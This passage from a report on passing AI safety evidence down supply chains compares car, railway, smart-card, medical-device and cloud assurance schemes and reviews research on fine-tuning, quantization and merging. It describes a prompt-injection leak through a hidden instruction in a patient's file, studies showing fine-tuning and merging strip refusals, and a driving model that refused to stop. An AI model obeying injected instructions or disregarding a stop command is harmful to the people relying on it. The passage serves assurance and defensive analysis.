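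Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses a stop-sign detector as an example. Vehicle engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. They calculate the acceptable chance of missing any one sign from the number the car will probably encounter. They then consider how many video frames the car's decision software needs and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. As a result, the detector must find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must also keep the position error within 1.2 metres.

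The vehicle team can give these numbers to the AI team to work from, but a detector could meet them and still fall short of what the vehicle needs. Read literally, the 95% requirement would allow a detector to miss one sign in twenty completely, as long as it recognised the others in every frame. Hawkins expects engineers to refine the requirements repeatedly as they design and test.

The AI team must also tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the detector fails a requirement or meets it only for some inputs. The vehicle team can then compensate, perhaps by checking its detections against a map. A duty like this would be useful for language models. If A knew that M was weak on children's doses, it would have to tell B, and B could route those questions to a pharmacist.

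*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for a whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that they have not done this for level 3 systems, which drive the car but may ask the driver to take over.

General-purpose models make this harder still. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, note that carmakers could previously insist on good practice from data collection to final testing. A carmaker that builds a large AI company's language model into its cars controls neither the data nor the training and sees little of the technical specification. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested four such models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's speech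 into vehicle commands, using 30 spoken commands for motorway, junction and parking scenarios. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers took under 0.1 seconds, but some of the models that do better on other tasks took many seconds, which is far too long for steering.

Anyone who puts a language model in this position assumes it will obey a stop command promptly, and a developer's general safety tests don't establish that. Feakins and colleagues present the experiment as proof that such failures exist, not as an estimate of how common they are, and newer models have since replaced the four they tested. They also found that ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to value alignment, meaning whether the system behaves as people intend.

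### Railway safety cases in three layers

European railway signalling uses a more explicit form of inheritance. The standard EN 50129 divides safety cases into three kinds. A generic product safety case covers a piece of equipment whatever its use, such as an axle counter, which counts train wheels to check whether a stretch of track is empty. A generic application safety case covers a class of systems, such as level crossings that use this axle counter. A specific application safety case covers one installation, such as the crossing at a particular village. The new edition, *EN 50129:2026* (2026), which the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC approved in April 2026, keeps this division between generic and specific systems.

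Safety-related application conditions link the layers. They are the conditions of use that the manufacturer's argument depends on. In a hypothetical case, the axle counter's maker might require that trains pass at no more than 250 km/h and that staff inspect the sensors every year. The author of the next safety case must either show that the design meets each condition or pass it on as a condition of the new safety case. The design of the crossing may meet the speed condition. The inspection condition will probably pass through all the layers into the railway's maintenance instructions.

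An independent assessor reviews the safety case, and the railway authority decides whether the system may enter service. Ireland's railway regulator, CRR, gives applicants a template in which generic safety cases can support the specific one, but only the specific one can support acceptance. This rule is sensible for AI too. A's safety case for M is at most a generic product safety case, so however good it is, it can't show that the pharmacy assistant is acceptable.

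The scheme's weakness is that authors can keep forwarding a condition until it reaches maintenance staff, and the authority gives its approval before those staff have carried out any inspections. The assessor can confirm that the instruction exists, but not that people will follow it for thirty years. The list also does not protect against a condition that the manufacturer never recognised, such as the competing data server that delayed the stop command in the robot experiments at York.

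### Certifying card software on a certified chip

Bank cards and passports contain a chip from one company and software from another. Both must resist attackers who may have physical access to the card. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has a procedure called composite evaluation for such products. A laboratory evaluates the chip, a certification body certifies it, and a laboratory later evaluates the finished card without re-evaluating the chip from scratch. The European cybersecurity association ECSO (2022) describes the aim as reusing as much of the certified component's evidence as possible.

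The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), part of a set of guidance for European certification bodies, sets the rules for who receives which documents. The software developer gets the chip's certification report, its user guidance and its security target, which describes the protection claimed for the chip. The laboratory that evaluates the card gets all of these and a confidential report from the chip's evaluator, and it can request special test chips. The software developer sees neither the confidential report nor the test chips.

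The template for that report, the Joint Interpretation Library's *ETR for composite evaluation*, has sections on attack scenarios, the chip's supporting functions, and the evaluator's observations and recommendations. The card's evaluator learns from the report how the chip was attacked and where the software has to help defend it, without the chip maker having to reveal any of this to its customer.

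The card's evaluator then concentrates on the combination of chip and software. It checks that the card's security target is compatible with the chip's, that the software's design complies with the chip's requirements, and that the companies delivered and combined the right versions. It also tests the functions of the finished card and does its own vulnerability analysis and penetration testing. Each task ends in a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. If the card passes, the certification body issues a certificate, and its report must name every earlier evaluation report the evaluator reused.

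The card's evaluator can reuse the chip report only if it submits its own results, including the penetration tests, before that report is 18 months old. In a longer chain, the 18 months run from the date of the oldest report. Suppose that one laboratory reported on a chip in January 2026, another reported on an operating system for that chip in November 2026, and a bank now wants to add a payment application. The payment application's evaluator has until July 2027 to submit its results. If attack methods improve substantially within the 18 months, the certification body can require a reassessment of the chip against the new methods.

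The Common Criteria also has an alternative called "composed" evaluation, but it can only show resistance to attackers up to the "enhanced-basic" level. Composite evaluation can go up to "high", and the Joint Interpretation Library describes it as more suitable for smart cards.

A certificate can still expire long before the product goes out of use. According to Eurosmart (2022), a trade association for the smart security industry, certificates under the EU scheme last at most five years, while identity documents are usually valid for ten. Development and issuance take further time, so the maker has to renew the certificate several times. The government learns from each renewal whether the chip still withstands current attacks, but renewal doesn't replace the chips in passports already in use. People who have downloaded a model's weights are in much the same position when researchers find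 a new way around its safeguards, because they still have the vulnerable copy.

### Confidential files that only the regulator reads

Some suppliers have trade secrets that a customer's regulator needs to see. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this for medical devices with master files, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines as reference sources that a person submits to the agency. A plastics company, for example, can send the FDA the exact formulation of a material and its test data. The company gives each customer a letter that authorises the FDA to consult the file when reviewing that customer's device. The customer puts the letter in its application and never sees the formulation.

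FDA's *Device Master Files* explains that one file can support many applications, for instance when several devices go through the same sterilisation process. The agency may inspect the supplier's factory. Once the agency has relied on the file to approve a device, the supplier can't withdraw the authorisation for that device, so a customer doesn't lose its approval because of a later dispute with the supplier.

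A master file has no required contents, although the FDA won't accept one without substantial confidential information. An incomplete or inaccurate file can harm the customer's application, and the customer can't check it beforehand. The customer also relies on the supplier to keep the product as the file describes it. The FDA warns that a change to the supplier's product or manufacturing could lead a customer to sell a device that differs from the approved one, so it tells suppliers to notify their customers before making changes.

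### How AI models compare

Four things make these schemes work: a component that stays fixed, an integrator that the supplier or evaluator can identify, a written specification, and an authority that checks the handover. Only the smart-card scheme fully has all four, and AI models usually fall short on most of them.

| Component | Stays fixed? | Known integrator? | Written specification? | Authority checks the handover? |
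|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car part developed as an SEooC | Yes, except for changes its specification covers | No, the supplier assumes one | Yes, with a safety manual | No, the integrator does |
| Car part with a DIA | Changes follow an agreed process | Yes | Yes | No, the companies do |
| Railway signalling product | Yes | Only at the specific application | Yes, with application conditions | Yes |
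| Smart-card chip | Yes | Yes | Yes, the security target | Yes |
| Material with a master file | Until the supplier changes it | Yes, the letter names it | No set contents | Yes |
| Hosted AI model | Only if the host keeps the version | Customer yes, use often not | Partial | Usually not |
| Open-weight AI model | The original file does, derivatives don't | Usually not | Partial | Usually not |

The SEooC shows that a supplier doesn't need to know who the integrator will be if it writes good assumptions and the integrator confirms them. This is encouraging for open-weight models, whose developers will never know most of their users. But the supplier of a car operating system can at least assume that a car company with safety engineers will read the manual, while A can't assume this about Hobbyist C.

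A missing specification is harder to make up for. The chip's security target and the stop-sign requirements give an evaluator something definite to test. A model's documentation typically reports test scores but doesn't guarantee a level of performance in a stated use. The invented contract between A and B in the previous section would supply part of the missing specification for one product.

An outside authority matters most when the integrator can't see the evidence. A carmaker can read its supplier's analyses, so the two companies can manage without an outside authority. The developer of a card's software can't read the attack report, and the medical device maker can't read the formulation, so both need somebody they trust to read those documents for them.

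### What AI developers could borrow

The rules on who sees what would work even for a modified model. A's testers could send a laboratory that tests B's assistant a confidential report on the attacks that succeeded or nearly succeeded against M. The laboratory would try the same attacks on B's tuned model, and B would receive only instructions for safe use. A master file would serve the same purpose if B's product needed a regulator's approval. Both arrangements need an institution to receive the secrets, and a private laboratory could do this sooner than a new regulator.

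Railway application conditions also transfer well. B would copy each of A's conditions into its own safety case and add either evidence that B meets the condition or the name of the party that must meet it. If B's fine-tuning has broken a condition on the weights, an assessor could see from the list which of A's claims need new evidence.

AI evidence should probably have an expiry date as well. Eighteen months seems too long when new attacks appear so often, so the power to demand an earlier reassessment would matter more than the date. The rule about the oldest report is worth copying unchanged. If B tests its tuned model in December 2026 but relies on A's tests for weapons knowledge from January 2025, the expiry date for that part of the argument should be counted from January 2025. Without this rule, a long chain of derivatives could look freshly tested when only the last modifier's tests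 were recent.

Reusing test results depends on the component being unmodified. Card software runs on the chip without changing its circuits, so the chip's evaluation remains valid. B's filter and its connection to a medicines database are comparable to card software. A system prompt is also comparable, but less so, because it leaves the weights unchanged but can change the model's answers considerably. B's laboratory would therefore have to test the combination more thoroughly than a card laboratory does. Fine-tuning is more like altering the chip. When a chip changes, its own certification body assesses the change, and the card's certification body builds on that assessment. No equivalent body assesses the change when B fine-tunes an open-weight model.

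Car standards leave some room for planned changes. ISO 26262 lets a supplier offer an SEooC with project-specific modifications, as long as the part's specification covers them. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 that ISO circulated in August 2024 has guidance on transfer learning (adapting a trained model to a new task), modifying models and distillation, but this guidance is in an informative annex and imposes no requirements. The 8-bit file in A's contract with B is a planned change of this kind. To cover fine-tuning as well, A would need to know how far a given kind of training can shift the model's safety behaviour.

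## Dividing safety controls between AI provider and customer

Cloud providers and their customers divide security work in writing, much as a carmaker and its supplier do in a Development Interface Agreement. They divide it by control, meaning a single safeguard such as locking the server room or deciding who gets an account. The pharmacy assistant also has controls. Developer A may filter M's answers, Company B may check doses, and Hospital E may decide which patient records the assistant can open.

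### Inherited and shared controls

When a government agency runs its website on a cloud platform, the platform's operator guards the building where the servers stand. The agency inherits that control, which means it cites the operator's safeguard in its own security plan. Other controls need work from both. The operator may supply software for two-step logins, but the agency has to switch it on and remove the accounts of people who leave. Security engineers often call a partly inherited control "hybrid". The term can mislead, because a template from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, uses "hybrid" for a provider's mix of company-wide and product-specific measures, and "shared" for a split between provider and customer.

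A customer responsibility matrix records how controls are divided between provider and customer, with a row for each control. *Release of Cloud.gov Pages Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2022) announced one for a government website platform. That matrix marks each listed control as the platform's responsibility, the customer's or shared, and shows which controls customers can inherit fully or partly.

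FedRAMP's restrictions on inheriting controls would suit AI. A provider can inherit controls only from services that FedRAMP has authorised. If any other supplier carries out a control, the provider remains fully responsible for it. An independent assessor must validate that customers can inherit the controls the provider offers. If a control can be inherited only in a particular use, the provider must describe that use in its security plan.

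Inheritance can run through several companies. Procore's *Shared Responsibility Model* covers construction software for government users. Procore inherits infrastructure controls from Amazon's government cloud. The agency using the software is responsible for authorising users, setting up multi-factor logins, enforcing rules for mobile devices and auditing accounts.

A customer may know that it owns a control and still not know how to set it. Since March 2026, FedRAMP's *Recommended Secure Configuration* has therefore required providers to publish guidance on secure settings as well as the matrix. An AI developer could do the same. Telling B that it owns the filtering is little help if B has to guess which filter settings A used in its tests.

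### What an audit report leaves to others

Private companies often rely on a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls over security and related matters. Auditors assume in SOC reports that customers do certain things themselves, and they call these conditions of use complementary user entity controls. Open Exam Prep's *22.3 Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for accountants, gives the example of a payroll company that may calculate wages accurately only if the client approves changes to the master file and reviews the payroll before release. If the client skips these steps, the report may not support the conclusion the client wants to draw from it.

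The service company's management chooses how the report treats the company's own suppliers, according to guidance available from the US Department of Labor (2022). The auditor also tests a supplier's relevant controls under the inclusive method, but not under the carve-out method. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* notes that a carve-out report must still describe what the supplier does and what types of controls the company expects it to have.

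Carve-outs are far more common, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*. They let the company finish its audit without the supplier's cooperation, and each keeps its own timetable. This is sensible because a large cloud provider could hardly work with every customer's auditor. But the reader of the company's report then has to obtain the supplier's own report, if there is one.

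Suppose B's SOC 2 report carves out A, and A's report carves out the cloud company whose servers it rents. Hospital E can't learn from B's clean report how A protects patients' questions. It also needs A's report and the cloud company's. The three reports may cover different months, and A's may cover its public chatbot but not its fine-tuning service. B's report may also list "supplier tests each model update" as an expected control when A has never promised to do so. Even together, the reports wouldn't show whether the assistant gives good advice, because SOC 2 covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

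The same guidance also describes an examination of a company's cybersecurity risk management, in which management is responsible for every control, even those a third party performs. B's safety case should follow that rule. B can cite A's evidence about M, but it can't exclude M from its argument that the assistant is safe.

### Five layers and one accountable party

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has adapted these ideas to AI. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and suggests evidence for each. The framework lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the companies that contributed, so some of the model developers whose duties it defines helped to write it.

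| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policy, regulation, staff training | The organisation using the system | Risk register, training records |
| Information | Data classification, privacy, access to data | That organisation and the model provider | Data lineage, consent records |
| Application | The product around the model | Application developer and agent-platform provider | Safety tests, tests of human override |
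| Platform | The services that run the model | Cloud provider and model provider | SOC 2 reports, guardrail settings |
| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider | Model cards, reports of simulated attacks |

The division also depends on how the customer obtains the system. The framework distinguishes finished applications such as ChatGPT, managed platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, platforms for building agents, and plain rented servers. The customer's responsibility grows in that order. A customer of a finished application has no duties in the model layer, while a customer of a managed platform must evaluate the models it chooses. A company that runs an open-weight model on rented servers is accountable for the model's safety. For this last case, the main matrix confusingly marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". The appendix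 is clearer and leaves the server company responsible for the hardware, storage and network.

The framework calls for exactly one accountable party for each activity. That party answers for the result, but another party may be responsible for doing the work. For staff training, for instance, the organisation using the system is accountable and the application developer is responsible. The rule is meant for cases where something goes wrong and the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the tenant and the application team blames the model.

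The framework is not always consistent with its own rule. For managed platforms, it marks documents retrieved for the model as "shared". For the most autonomous agents, it assigns accountability for the agent's behaviour to both the agent-platform provider and the application developer. Splitting an activity further could often restore the rule. For example, one party could choose the documents and another could secure the software that fetches them.

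The most important line for derivatives is the definition of a model provider, which includes anyone who significantly modifies an existing model for distribution. Company B fits this description when it posts its tuned weights on a public hub, and Hobbyist C probably does too. Each would then have to validate its model's security and safety, document the model and publish its vulnerabilities.

The framework does not define "significantly," which makes a hosted fine-tune hard to classify. If A keeps the tuned weights on its own servers, B distributes a product but not a model. But B has done more than the "light customization" that the framework allows an application developer, which it illustrates with writing prompts and supplying documents. A separate table makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for it. If A is the model provider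 in that row, A is accountable for a change whose purpose and data B chose. B is the better candidate to be accountable for the change itself, because only B knows what the assistant is for.

### The prompt-injection example

The framework gives the example of a prompt injection attack on a customer-service chatbot, in which an attacker hides or inserts instructions in text that the model reads. The attack gets past the chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database.

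Under the framework, each party is responsible for part of the failure. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from each other, which limits the damage. The application developer should have checked inputs and restricted the chatbot's access to the database. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot could access and planned how to respond to incidents.

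This helps organise repairs because four teams can start work without first agreeing on who was at fault. It doesn't settle who pays, because the framework leaves liability and penalties to law and contracts. It recommends that companies write remedies into their agreements at each boundary. Norhashim, in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on a discussion in Singapore, notes two limits on that advice. Laws on unfair contract terms restrict how much risk a company can pass on, and customers with few developers to choose from may have to accept the terms they are offered.

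The public is not a party to these arrangements either. If B's assistant recommends a dangerous dose, it will matter little to the patient that the matrix assigns the fault to A. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024 and ordered it to pay $812.02.

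### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit known for its catalogue of cloud controls, goes into more detail. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the Alliance's updated matrix of June 2026, which has 247 controls in 18 domains. Each control has an owner, and there is separate guidance for model providers, application providers, cloud providers, customers and the companies that connect AI services. The matrix contains the Alliance's whole cloud catalogue, so much of it covers ordinary matters such as data centres and staff devices. A domain on model security adds 13 controls, and other domains cover AI topics such as prompt injection.

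The matrix allows shared ownership of controls, as Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* observed of the first version. This is looser than the Coalition's rule and probably closer to what companies will sign. The definition of a model provider is stricter, however. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) includes anyone who develops, trains and distributes a fine-tuned model, even if the change is not significant. On this reading, B becomes a model provider even if it publishes only a small adapter.

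One control calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, and the guidelines call for another after any significant change. Fine-tuning a model for medical questions ought to count as such a change. But the guidelines also focus each provider's assessment on the components it is responsible for, so B's assessor could finish without examining M. The reader also has to check who did the assessment, because a company can enter the Alliance's public registry at Level 1 by submitting its own answers to the 320-question questionnaire, while Level 2 requires a third-party audit.

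### Two matrices for the pharmacy assistant

In the hosted version of the invented example, B sends its training data to A, which fine-tunes M and runs the result on its own servers. In the other version, B downloads M's weights and does both itself. Hospital E uses the assistant in either case. A reasonable division, with one accountable party for each activity, might look like this:

| Activity | Hosted fine-tune | Downloaded weights | New owner? |
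|---|---|---|---|
| Test M for dangerous capabilities before release | A | A | No |
| Choose and check the medical training data | B | B | No |
| Screen the fine-tuning job for misuse | A | B | Yes |
| Test the tuned model's advice and refusals | B | B | No |
| Protect the tuned weights and the servers | A | B | Yes |
| Run the general misuse filter | A | B | Yes |
| Check doses in each answer | B | B | No |
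| Watch the logs for abuse | A | B | Yes |
| Withdraw a tuned model with a serious flaw | A | B | Yes |
| Decide which patient records it can open | E | E | No |

Five of the ten controls in the table change owner, and all five concern running the model or policing its use. Screening is weaker after the move because B would be checking itself for misuse, and a malicious company would skip the check.

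B remains responsible for the rows about the quality of the advice. A's safety tests covered only M, not the hosted fine-tune, though B could easily assume otherwise because A's name is on the service. The hosted version saves B work but makes it depend on a filter it can't inspect. B also needs to know exactly which of A's safeguards run on the service.

### A dispute over which version to test

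The safeguards that apply can depend on how a customer accesses the model. In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* tested models on election questions through developer interfaces, which other companies use to connect their software to a model. Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would use its Meta AI product, which mostly directed people to official sources. Proof News found that Meta's guide for developers didn't mention elections.

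Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that testers repeated a handful of questions on the consumer products. Meta AI and Google's Gemini gave stock answers that weren't very informative but, unlike the answers from the developer interfaces, weren't inaccurate. Anthropic had said that its election safeguards would reach its own chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer version later.

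Differences like these can arise because some safeguards are outside the model. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes such safeguards, including an election banner and web search. The banner is part of Anthropic's own application, so another company's product won't have one unless that company builds it. Repeating a handful of questions isn't enough to measure how much such safeguards contribute. That would require asking both interfaces the same questions on the same days and recording which safeguards were active.

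B can learn little about the service it buys from tests of A's public chatbot. A's responsibility matrix should have a separate column for each interface and list the safeguards that run by default. If a safeguard exists only in A's own application, the matrix should list B as its owner, and A should tell B this before B launches the assistant.

### When every owner has done its part

A matrix shows who should do the work, but separate evidence is needed to show that the work succeeded. The Coalition's framework provides some of this evidence by asking for penetration tests, reports of simulated attacks and, for fairly autonomous agents, quarterly tests of whether a human can intervene. Highly autonomous agents need a test of the emergency stop every month or after each deployment. Other items on the framework's list, such as policies and training records, are much weaker evidence. A model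 card that lists a weakness to prompt injection is good evidence that A disclosed the weakness, but not that B did anything about it. B could add a column to its own matrix for the latest test of each control and the model version tested. Several of these entries would be out of date after fine-tuning.

Failures that require two layers to fail together are a harder problem. Suppose a referral letter in a patient's file contains a hidden instruction to list other patients' medicines. A warned in its documentation that M sometimes follows such instructions. B restricted the assistant to records that E had approved, and E had approved the records of the whole ward because its pharmacists treat everyone there. A, B and E all did what their rows required, but the assistant still reveals the other patients' medicines.

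Failure rates for the separate layers can be misleading here. If M obeys 2% of injected instructions, A may reasonably describe it as fairly resistant, but an attacker can try many wordings. If 100 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker who learns from failed attempts could do better. The access restriction therefore has to hold even when M obeys the attacker, which it doesn't in this example.

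The combination needs its own row. E is the natural owner because it controls the real permissions, though it would need B's help. The two could plant instructions in dummy records and see what the assistant reveals. They could also limit each conversation to the patient whom the pharmacist is treating, which would block this leak however M behaves. The Coalition's implementation plan has companies rehearse incidents and test coordination with vendors in the third month. A rehearsal on paper can reveal that nobody knows whom to call at A, but finding out whether the attack works requires testing the connected system.

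### Audits that downstream companies could cite

B and E can test their own layers, but they can't see how A trained M, how it protects the weights or whether it left bad results out of its published tests. FedRAMP deals with a similar problem by allowing inheritance only from services it has authorised. AI developers have no equivalent status that a downstream auditor could rely on.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It argues that publishing more information won't be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. Auditors would therefore get secure access to non-public material, such as model internals, training processes and staff interviews.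 They would examine the whole organisation, since testing one model can miss risks from weak security or poor decisions.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier developers. Their near-term goal for the leading frontier developers is Level 2, which involves more access and less reliance on the company's statements. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Each finding would include its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stopped holding, possibly within days or weeks of the audit.

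This last feature would make the audits more useful downstream. Suppose an auditor confirms that A tested M for weapons knowledge as it claims, and separately that A investigates reported flaws promptly. Once B fine-tunes M, the first finding no longer covers the product, but the second still holds because it concerns A's conduct. B's auditor could cite that finding, note its assurance level and spend the time saved on the tuned model. B's report might still carve A out, but E would have an independent report on A to read alongside it.

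Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, that there are too few qualified auditors, and that auditors may go easy on companies that pay them. They suggest paying auditors in other ways and creating a body to oversee them. The proposal covers only models within about a year of the state of the art, and B may well have chosen an older or smaller one because it was cheaper to run.

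Confidentiality would be a problem even for a model that the audits cover. Under the proposal, company boards and executives, and sometimes regulators, would see the full report. Other readers, normally including B's auditor, would get a summary or a redacted version. The auditor would need A's permission to read the rest and learn which attacks nearly succeeded against M, and so which ones to try first on the tuned model. A smart-card laboratory receives the confidential report on the chip in much the same way.

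## What fine-tuning, merging, compression and distillation do to safety properties

In experiments, ordinary changes to a model often weaken its refusals and occasionally strengthen them, so B's auditor can't safely save work by presuming that a derivative keeps its base model's safety properties. A model's knowledge and flaws are more likely to carry over. The parts of A's safety case that depend on M refusing to help are therefore the least likely to hold for B's assistant, which probably still has any dangerous knowledge that M has.

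### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of questions and answers. The data contained nothing harmful, but both models gave more harmful answers afterwards. Other researchers found the same effect in more models and with other data, including school maths problems. Later work has looked at how large and how predictable the effect is.

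In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning substantially raised the share of unsafe requests that models fulfilled, for every combination of model and dataset. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples from each of several datasets, for five passes through the data. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. This produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, or saved stages of training. An automatic judge counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

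The size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes over Dolly, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the answers are). Llama's average was lower at a temperature of zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one run could have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no discernible difference for Mistral. One fine-tuned Llama model rebuked a user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another. If B tests one version of its assistant once, the result could easily make the assistant look safer than it is. Retraining on the same data with a new seed could also change the score by several points.

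Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage, which suggests that the cause is unfamiliar content and not the training procedure. GPT-4o-mini became safer when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's hosted service, probably because OpenAI adds safeguards that customers can't see. It is unclear how much safety training the two open models had before fine-tuning, because the paper calls them instruction-tuned but links to the versions without "Instruct" in their names.

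The results are less alarming for methods that train only a few extra parameters. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two cleaned sets of conversations. They analysed 235 variants after discarding 29 that crashed or could no longer hold a useful conversation. On 330 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

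This average hides large differences between methods. LoRA and IA³, a similar adapter method, often made the models safer. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which train a string of artificial tokens to put in front of each request, more often made them less safe. P-Tuning reduced safety in all eleven categories of harm, even though it doesn't change the base model's weights. A contract that identifies M only by the checksum of its weights would therefore still cover a derivative made this way. To exclude such derivatives, A would also have to specify what may be fed into the model alongside a request.

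The results also depended on the base model. Gemma was the only one with a significant average decline, while Qwen improved slightly. Results varied most for Mistral, whose documentation mentions no specific safety training. The researchers also trained 96 variants on programming examples, which became significantly less safe overall.

Fraser and colleagues also used LoRA, so the method alone can't explain why their results were so much worse. The models, data and tests all differed. Taraghi and colleagues used quality-filtered conversations from chat models, which may be closer to what the models they fine-tuned would have written anyway. B can't predict the effect of its own data from either study. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measures the loss of safety in published fine-tuned models before trying to patch them.

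### Why refusals are easy to lose

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, from an enormous amount of text. Developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards, with far fewer examples. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this later stage often changes the weights only modestly. The model may learn to act safely on the surface while its underlying representations stay much the same. If someone then trains it on maths, that training doesn't reward it for refusing, and the new updates can overwrite its refusals.

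*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. If a model begins with an apology, a refusal usually follows. The weights most responsible for safety are also few, and largely separate from those that make the model useful. A change can therefore remove many refusals while barely affecting usefulness scores, and a modifier who tests only usefulness will miss the loss.

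This explanation fits the finding that training a model on its own answers does little harm, since learning them requires little change. But the explanation doesn't predict which models are fragile. Ma and colleagues looked for a pattern in the weights that would identify the base models most vulnerable to attack, and found none.

### Compression

Many quantization methods round a model's weights and also, like fine-tuning, train the model a little, using a small calibration dataset to recover lost quality. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Before quantization, Llama complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and Gemma with 9.2%. The table shows the percentages after quantization with ten harmless calibration examples.

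| Method | Llama, 8-bit | Llama, 4-bit | Gemma, 8-bit | Gemma, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1 | 18.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 37.1 | 39.4 |

The compression method mattered far more than whether the model was compressed to 8 or 4 bits. Llama scored 6.65 out of 10 on a standard test of conversation quality before compression and between 6.40 and 6.75 afterward, so someone who compared only these scores would have thought the compressed models equivalent to the original.

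These figures can't separate the effect of rounding from the effect of training. A fourth method, AWQ, involves no training, so it gives a cleaner comparison. Chen and colleagues tested it with more random sampling, which by itself raised the uncompressed Llama's rate from 0.3% to 29.8%. After AWQ, the rate was 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits. Rounding therefore seems to do some damage too, but much less than a comparison with 0.3% would suggest.

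The calibration data can matter more than the method. When the ten examples were harmful or encouraged unsafe compliance, the rates reached 85.3%, so anyone who reuses a compressed file should find out what its maker calibrated it on. Both models are several generations old, and the exact numbers may not apply to current ones, but the results support the invented contract's requirement that A test the specific 8-bit file it permits. Chen and colleagues also developed a repair that adjusts only the weights most important for safety, which brought the compressed models back to about their original level.

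### Merging with an unsafe parent

Recent results suggest that the effect of merging in a bad model depends on what is wrong with it, which qualifies the subtitle of Hammoud and colleagues' 2024 paper on merging, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used adapters trained on bad medical or financial advice. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter in equal parts with a harmless one, Qwen2.5-14B kept only 1% of this misalignment and Llama-3.1-8B kept none. When they merged the medical and financial adapters, the models kept 95% and 92% respectively.

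The bad medical advice faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. With 60% of the weight on the medical adapter, Qwen kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. So if Hobbyist C merges B's pharmacy model with others and checks the blend using general questions, the blend could pass and still give dangerous advice about medicines.

When models are merged, a loss of refusals fades more slowly than broad misalignment. Ma and colleagues built 120 merged models from three base models, adding either a maths model or an "uncensored" model altered to stop refusing. As the weight of the uncensored parent increased, the share of 400 harmful requests that the merged models fulfilled rose steadily, from 20% to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17% to 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. At a weight of 0.6, about 64% of the full increase had appeared in Qwen and 37% in Llama.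 In Zhou and Rodolà's experiment, only 10% and 5% of the broad misalignment remained at the same weight. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the models and tests differ.

Merging with the maths parent did not make Qwen or Llama less safe. Their safety scores improved, though Ma and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to how the judges scored copyright requests. The third model, Mistral, already fulfilled 48% of the harmful requests before merging, and merging with either parent made it less safe. The choice among four merging methods made almost no difference.

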